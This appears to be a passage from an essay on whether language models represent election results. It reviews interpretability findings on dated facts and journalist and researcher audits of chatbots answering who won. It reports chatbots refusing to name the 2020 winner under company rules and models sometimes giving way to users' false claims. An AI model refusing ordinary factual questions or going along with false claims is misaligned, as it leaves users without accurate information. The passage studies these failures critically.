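People contradict themselves too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) reviews evidence on teachers and examiners, going back to experiments in 1912 and 1913 in which teachers' marks for identical exams differed by dozens of points. In a recent study by Messer and colleagues, 28 graders of programming work used the same marking guide but hardly agreed with each other, and individual graders were inconsistent when they marked the same work again. In one set of British medical exams, differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass-or-fail result in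 25.

Inconsistency alone does not show that a system represents nothing, since these examiners marked inconsistently even though they had read the essays. But an essay has no exactly correct mark, and people are far more consistent about some other things. In *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025), people answered two differently worded versions of personality questionnaires, and the consistency of their answers ranged from about 0.88 to 0.93 on a scale where 0.8 counts as good. The participants were highly educated and aged 18 to 30, which may have made their answers more consistent.

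People are probably most consistent about simple facts. Elazar and colleagues remark that people rarely contradict themselves the way BERT's predictions did. Someone who knows who won in 2024 might misread a question with two negatives, but would notice the mistake when a friend repeated the question slowly. A model that named Trump after one ordinary wording and Harris after another would do worse than that person, even if it was as consistent as a trained examiner.

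## What chatbots have said about who won

"Trump won" is true of the 2016 and 2024 US presidential elections and false of the 2020 election. A system that had learned only that "Trump" and "won" often occur together would be right about two of the three. Journalists and researchers have asked chatbots about these elections for years, and the answers provide a natural test of whether models attach the claim to the right year. The test is poorly controlled, because a chatbot's answer depends on more than its language model.

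### Attaching a fact to a year

Text from 2018 correctly calls Trump the president, and text from 2022 correctly calls Biden the president. A model trained on both has to connect each name with a time period.

In *Does Time Have Its Place?*, Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of three small models that recall dated facts. (This is not the Park who studied linear representations.) They used facts about presidents, company heads and athletes' teams, with prompts such as "In 2009, the name of president of South Korea was". In each model, they found one or two attention heads that mattered for dated facts but not for constant ones, such as how many sides a triangle has.

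Switching these heads off lowered the average probability of the right answer to questions that included a date from 29.7% to 25.6% in Llama 2 and from 35.4% to 26.0% in Phi-3 mini. Results on facts that don't change over time shifted by less than one percentage point. Llama 2 then often named the president of a different year. The heads also responded, though more weakly, to "In the year the Summer Olympics were held in Athens", so they don't just react to numbers.

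Park, Yoon and colleagues then took a head's output from prompts that Llama 2 answered correctly and added it to the computation for prompts that it got wrong. In one case, the answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, the right president for the date. The output of a head is a vector, so adding a vector can change which period an answer belongs to. The right answer kept most of its probability without these heads, so they are only part of the mechanism.

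### Four causes of a wrong or missing answer

When a chatbot gets an election wrong or doesn't answer, there are at least four possible causes:

- The fact was missing from training. The event came after the training cut-off, or too few documents mentioned it.
- The chatbot retrieved false text, and the model repeated it.
- A company rule blocked the answer, whatever the model could have said.
- The model gave way to the user. It would have answered a neutral question correctly but went along with a false claim.

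A blocked answer is not evidence about what the model represents. A model that gives in to pressure may still represent the right result in its hidden states. The model that Feng and colleagues studied represented who had which job even when it answered wrongly. The sceptic's best evidence would be a wrong answer to a neutral question about a well-documented election, given without search or special instructions. Hardly any of the publicly reported failures clearly meet these conditions.

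Two of the causes were visible the day Biden withdrew from the presidential race in July 2024. According to Futurism's *Newsflash, Buddy*, ChatGPT still described Biden as a candidate an hour after the news broke, presumably because it didn't have the news. Microsoft's Copilot declined to answer when asked who was running for president, but almost immediately gave correct answers to direct questions about Biden's withdrawal. Copilot had access to the news, so a restriction triggered by the first question's wording seems to have blocked the answer.

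### After the training cut-off

A model whose training ended before November 2024 can't name the winner unless someone supplies the news. But if its training text ran to August 2024 and the prompt gave the date as February 2025, it could infer that Biden was almost certainly no longer president, even though it couldn't tell whether Trump or Harris had won.

Chatbots have often given out-of-date answers about elections. WAMC's *UMass researcher, colleagues tackle AI-produced election misinformation in new study* (2026) describes a study of 107 answers from the free version of ChatGPT on October 25, 2024. Nearly 10% were inaccurate, and some still described Biden as a candidate. ChatGPT also described Roy Cooper as running for re-election as governor of North Carolina. Cooper had won re-election in 2020 and could not run for a third term in a row, so this error looks more like a claim about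 2020 applied to 2024 than a lack of recent news.

Reuters' *Meta seeks urgent fix to AI chatbot's confusion* (2025) reports a test from three days after Trump's second inauguration. Meta's chatbot answered that the current president was Joe Biden, then added that, according to the most recent information, Trump had taken office on January 20. It did not reconcile the two statements. Meta could hardly have retrained the model in three days, so the first probably came from training and the second from a search or from text that Meta had added.

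Web search solves this problem only if the chatbot uses it. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, ChatGPT failed to correctly answer a question from the magazine *Wired* about the US attack on Caracas in January 2026. Two days after the attack, ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. Researchers at the Tow Center concluded that ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched.

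Developers also put information in a model's prompt. According to Anthropic, the Claude apps start every conversation with a system prompt, a set of background instructions that includes the current date. Software that developers connect to Claude through the API doesn't get this prompt. Coconote's notes on a leaked version, *Insights on Claude's Leaked System Prompt* (2025), report a line saying that Trump beat Harris. If the notes are right, Claude could name the winner from this line, so a correct answer in the apps would not show that the result was in its weights.

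The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, audited six models in June 2026 by putting 2,400 prompts to them with web search switched on (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). DeepSeek's model gave dates from the 2024 election 15 times, and in 36 answers it treated the current election as one in 2025. Anthropic's model made the first mistake nine times and the second three times. The researchers reached both models through an API, so some of these errors may also have happened because the models weren't given the date.

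A model trained on text from Biden's term should name Biden, so outdated answers do not support the invariance reading. But comparing older and newer models is weaker evidence against that reading than Slocum and colleagues' Kansas experiment, because the models differ in many other ways.

### Alexa and the stolen election

*Amazon's Alexa has been claiming the 2020 election was stolen* (The Washington Post, October 2023) reported that Alexa, when asked about fraud in the 2020 race, answered that the election had been stolen through massive fraud, citing the video site Rumble. Alexa also claimed that Trump had won Pennsylvania, citing a contributor to Amazon's crowdsourced answers.

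When the reporters asked who had won in 2020, Alexa correctly named Biden and cited Reuters. When they asked whether the results were fraudulent, it answered that there was no evidence of widespread fraud and cited CNN. The answer depended on which source the question's wording brought up. Amazon said the false answers were errors that Alexa had given a small number of times, and blocked the ones the newspaper had pointed out.

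This inconsistency probably has nothing to do with a language model, although it looks like what the engineer on The Motte would predict. The Decoder's *Amazon's Alexa cites an unverified source claiming the 2020 election was stolen* also attributes the problem to Alexa's sources. Alexa then mostly matched questions to answers from elsewhere. ChatGPT, which uses a language model, firmly rejected the claim that the election was stolen in the same newspaper's tests.

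Language models can repeat bad sources too. Shortly before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, a video probably altered with AI accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* reports that Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Copilot all repeated the accusation when NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, asked about it. After fact-checkers had debunked the video, AFP tested the tools and they cited the fact-checks. Microsoft and Google attributed the change to newer reporting. If they are right, the answers could have changed without any change to the models' weights.

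### Chatbots that wouldn't name a winner

In June 2024, Gemini and Copilot would not give the result of the 2020 election or any other election, as Gilbert (2024) reported in *Google’s and Microsoft’s AI Chatbots Refuse to Say Who Won*. Missing training data could not explain this, because the 2020 result appears in a vast number of documents. According to The Decoder, Google confirmed that Gemini avoided election results worldwide, and Microsoft said it planned to send some election questions to its search engine.

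Microsoft did not restrict Copilot uniformly. In a 2024 mailing-list post, *Google and Microsoft AI and political elections*, Miles reported that Copilot had named Biden as the winner with 306 electoral votes. In answers that San Diego State University published from September 2024, Copilot rejected the claim that the election was stolen, while another chatbot declined to discuss it and suggested Google Search.

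By the 2026 midterms, some companies had reversed their approach. According to *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026), OpenAI and Google supplied live results from the Associated Press, and Anthropic had Claude search the web and refer users to authoritative sources. Because the companies decided in both years where the answer should come from, neither a refusal in 2024 nor a correct answer on election night in 2026 shows whether a model had learned who won.

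### Grok and the 2020 election

*Elon Musk’s Grok AI chatbot falsely claims Trump won* (Claridge, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot, told a user on X that it believed Trump had won in 2020. This case seems to support the sceptic most. Many people have written this false claim, so word association alone could produce it.

But Grok's models have also given the right answer. Opper, a software company, put the question to six models, including Grok 4.1 Fast, in *Did Donald Trump win the 2020 presidential election*, and all six answered no. In Opper's *Trump was right the election was rigged*, Grok 4.20 rejected the claim in the title. In the audit by de la Fuente and colleagues, Grok 4.3 was the only model to refute every false claim about elections in the test. These are different versions in different settings, so their answers don't show that the Grok on X had the right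 answer available, but they make it less likely that Grok models in general lack it.

In its reply on X, Grok may have drawn on posts there that made the same claim, followed the user's lead, or been influenced by xAI's instructions, and we can't tell which from the reply alone. In July 2025, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims (Czopek, 2025). A few months earlier, Grok had briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Trump spread misinformation, which the company blamed on an employee, according to Nolan (2025) in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*. So xAI could change what Grok told people about politics without training a new model.

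### Users who push false claims

Researchers at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute in New York, posed as people who believe an election was stolen and repeatedly questioned chatbots' answers. Lawrence Norden, one of the researchers, says in Hendrix (2026), *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that every chatbot disputed every conspiracy theory. The result surprised him, and it contrasts with tests of sycophancy, in which models readily agree with users. One in three answers still contained a factual error, so the chatbots were more reliable about whether fraud had decided an election than about the details.

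De la Fuente and colleagues got similar results with leading questions such as "Did Dominion voting machines switch votes in the 2020 election in Ohio?" The models refuted the false claim in 91% of the English answers and affirmed it in 4 of 300. They did best on specific claims about past elections. The researchers think this is because journalists have checked the famous claims so often. Five of the six models failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina.

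These results count against a simple account based on word association. "Stolen" occurs near "2020 election" in a lot of text, so a model that only continued the user's sentence in the most familiar way should have agreed much more often. But the models could search the web and may have taken their refutations from articles they found. Developers may also have trained them to resist these particular claims.

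Questions about recent falsehoods test a chatbot's search more than what it learned in training. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes 30 questions based on false stories that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. Chatbots corrected the false story about three-quarters of the time.

An answer that neither affirms nor denies a claim is harder to interpret. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes an audit of five models in early 2024 that included asking Claude about voter fraud in Georgia. Inc.'s *AI Chatbots Like GPT-4 Share Harmful Misinformation, Study Says* quotes Claude's reply that it had no definitive evidence "one way or the other" and that reasonable people could disagree. Claude may have lacked the information, or its training may have taught it to sound neutral on any political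 dispute. In the second case, the company rule would be in the model's weights, so removing the system prompt would not remove it.

### The product and the model

Companies often object that auditors didn't test the version of a chatbot that the public uses. After the 2024 audit, Meta pointed out that Llama 2 was a model for developers. CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says* reports that Meta put the same questions to its consumer chatbot and found that most answers directed people to election authorities. In October 2026, another audit found that Claude gave wrong or outdated information on about a third of voting questions. Anthropic replied that the researchers had used the API for part of the work, so some safeguards may have been inactive. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026)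 reports that the auditors had compared the API with the website and found similar results.

The consumer product is what matters to voters, but the developer version is usually better for testing what a model represents, because fewer other components affect the answer. A response that links to an election authority may protect the voter, but it doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

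Chatbot products also change faster than the models behind them. Researchers at Princeton had people ask ChatGPT election questions from their own accounts before the 2026 midterms and again about a week after. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you* (2026) reports that 78% of the answers to people seeking voting advice cited the voting-information service Democracy Works before the election, and none did afterwards. Answers that named a better-matching candidate rose from 2 of 576 to 34 of 616. The later questions were in the past tense ("Who should I have voted for?"), which may explain part of the change, but the fact that the citations disappeared suggests that OpenAI had changed the product.

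Outsiders can't always find out what a company has added. Willison, a programmer who studies system prompts, found in September 2026 that important parts of Claude's system prompt were unpublished. De la Fuente and colleagues ran each of the 2,400 prompts in their audit only once, so a single wrong answer could also have resulted from an unlucky choice of tokens.

A better test would be to ask a model with public weights about the three elections, repeating each question many times, with search off and no added instructions. This would remove retrieval and most company rules as explanations, but it wouldn't show whether the model tracks the results or only the reports of them.
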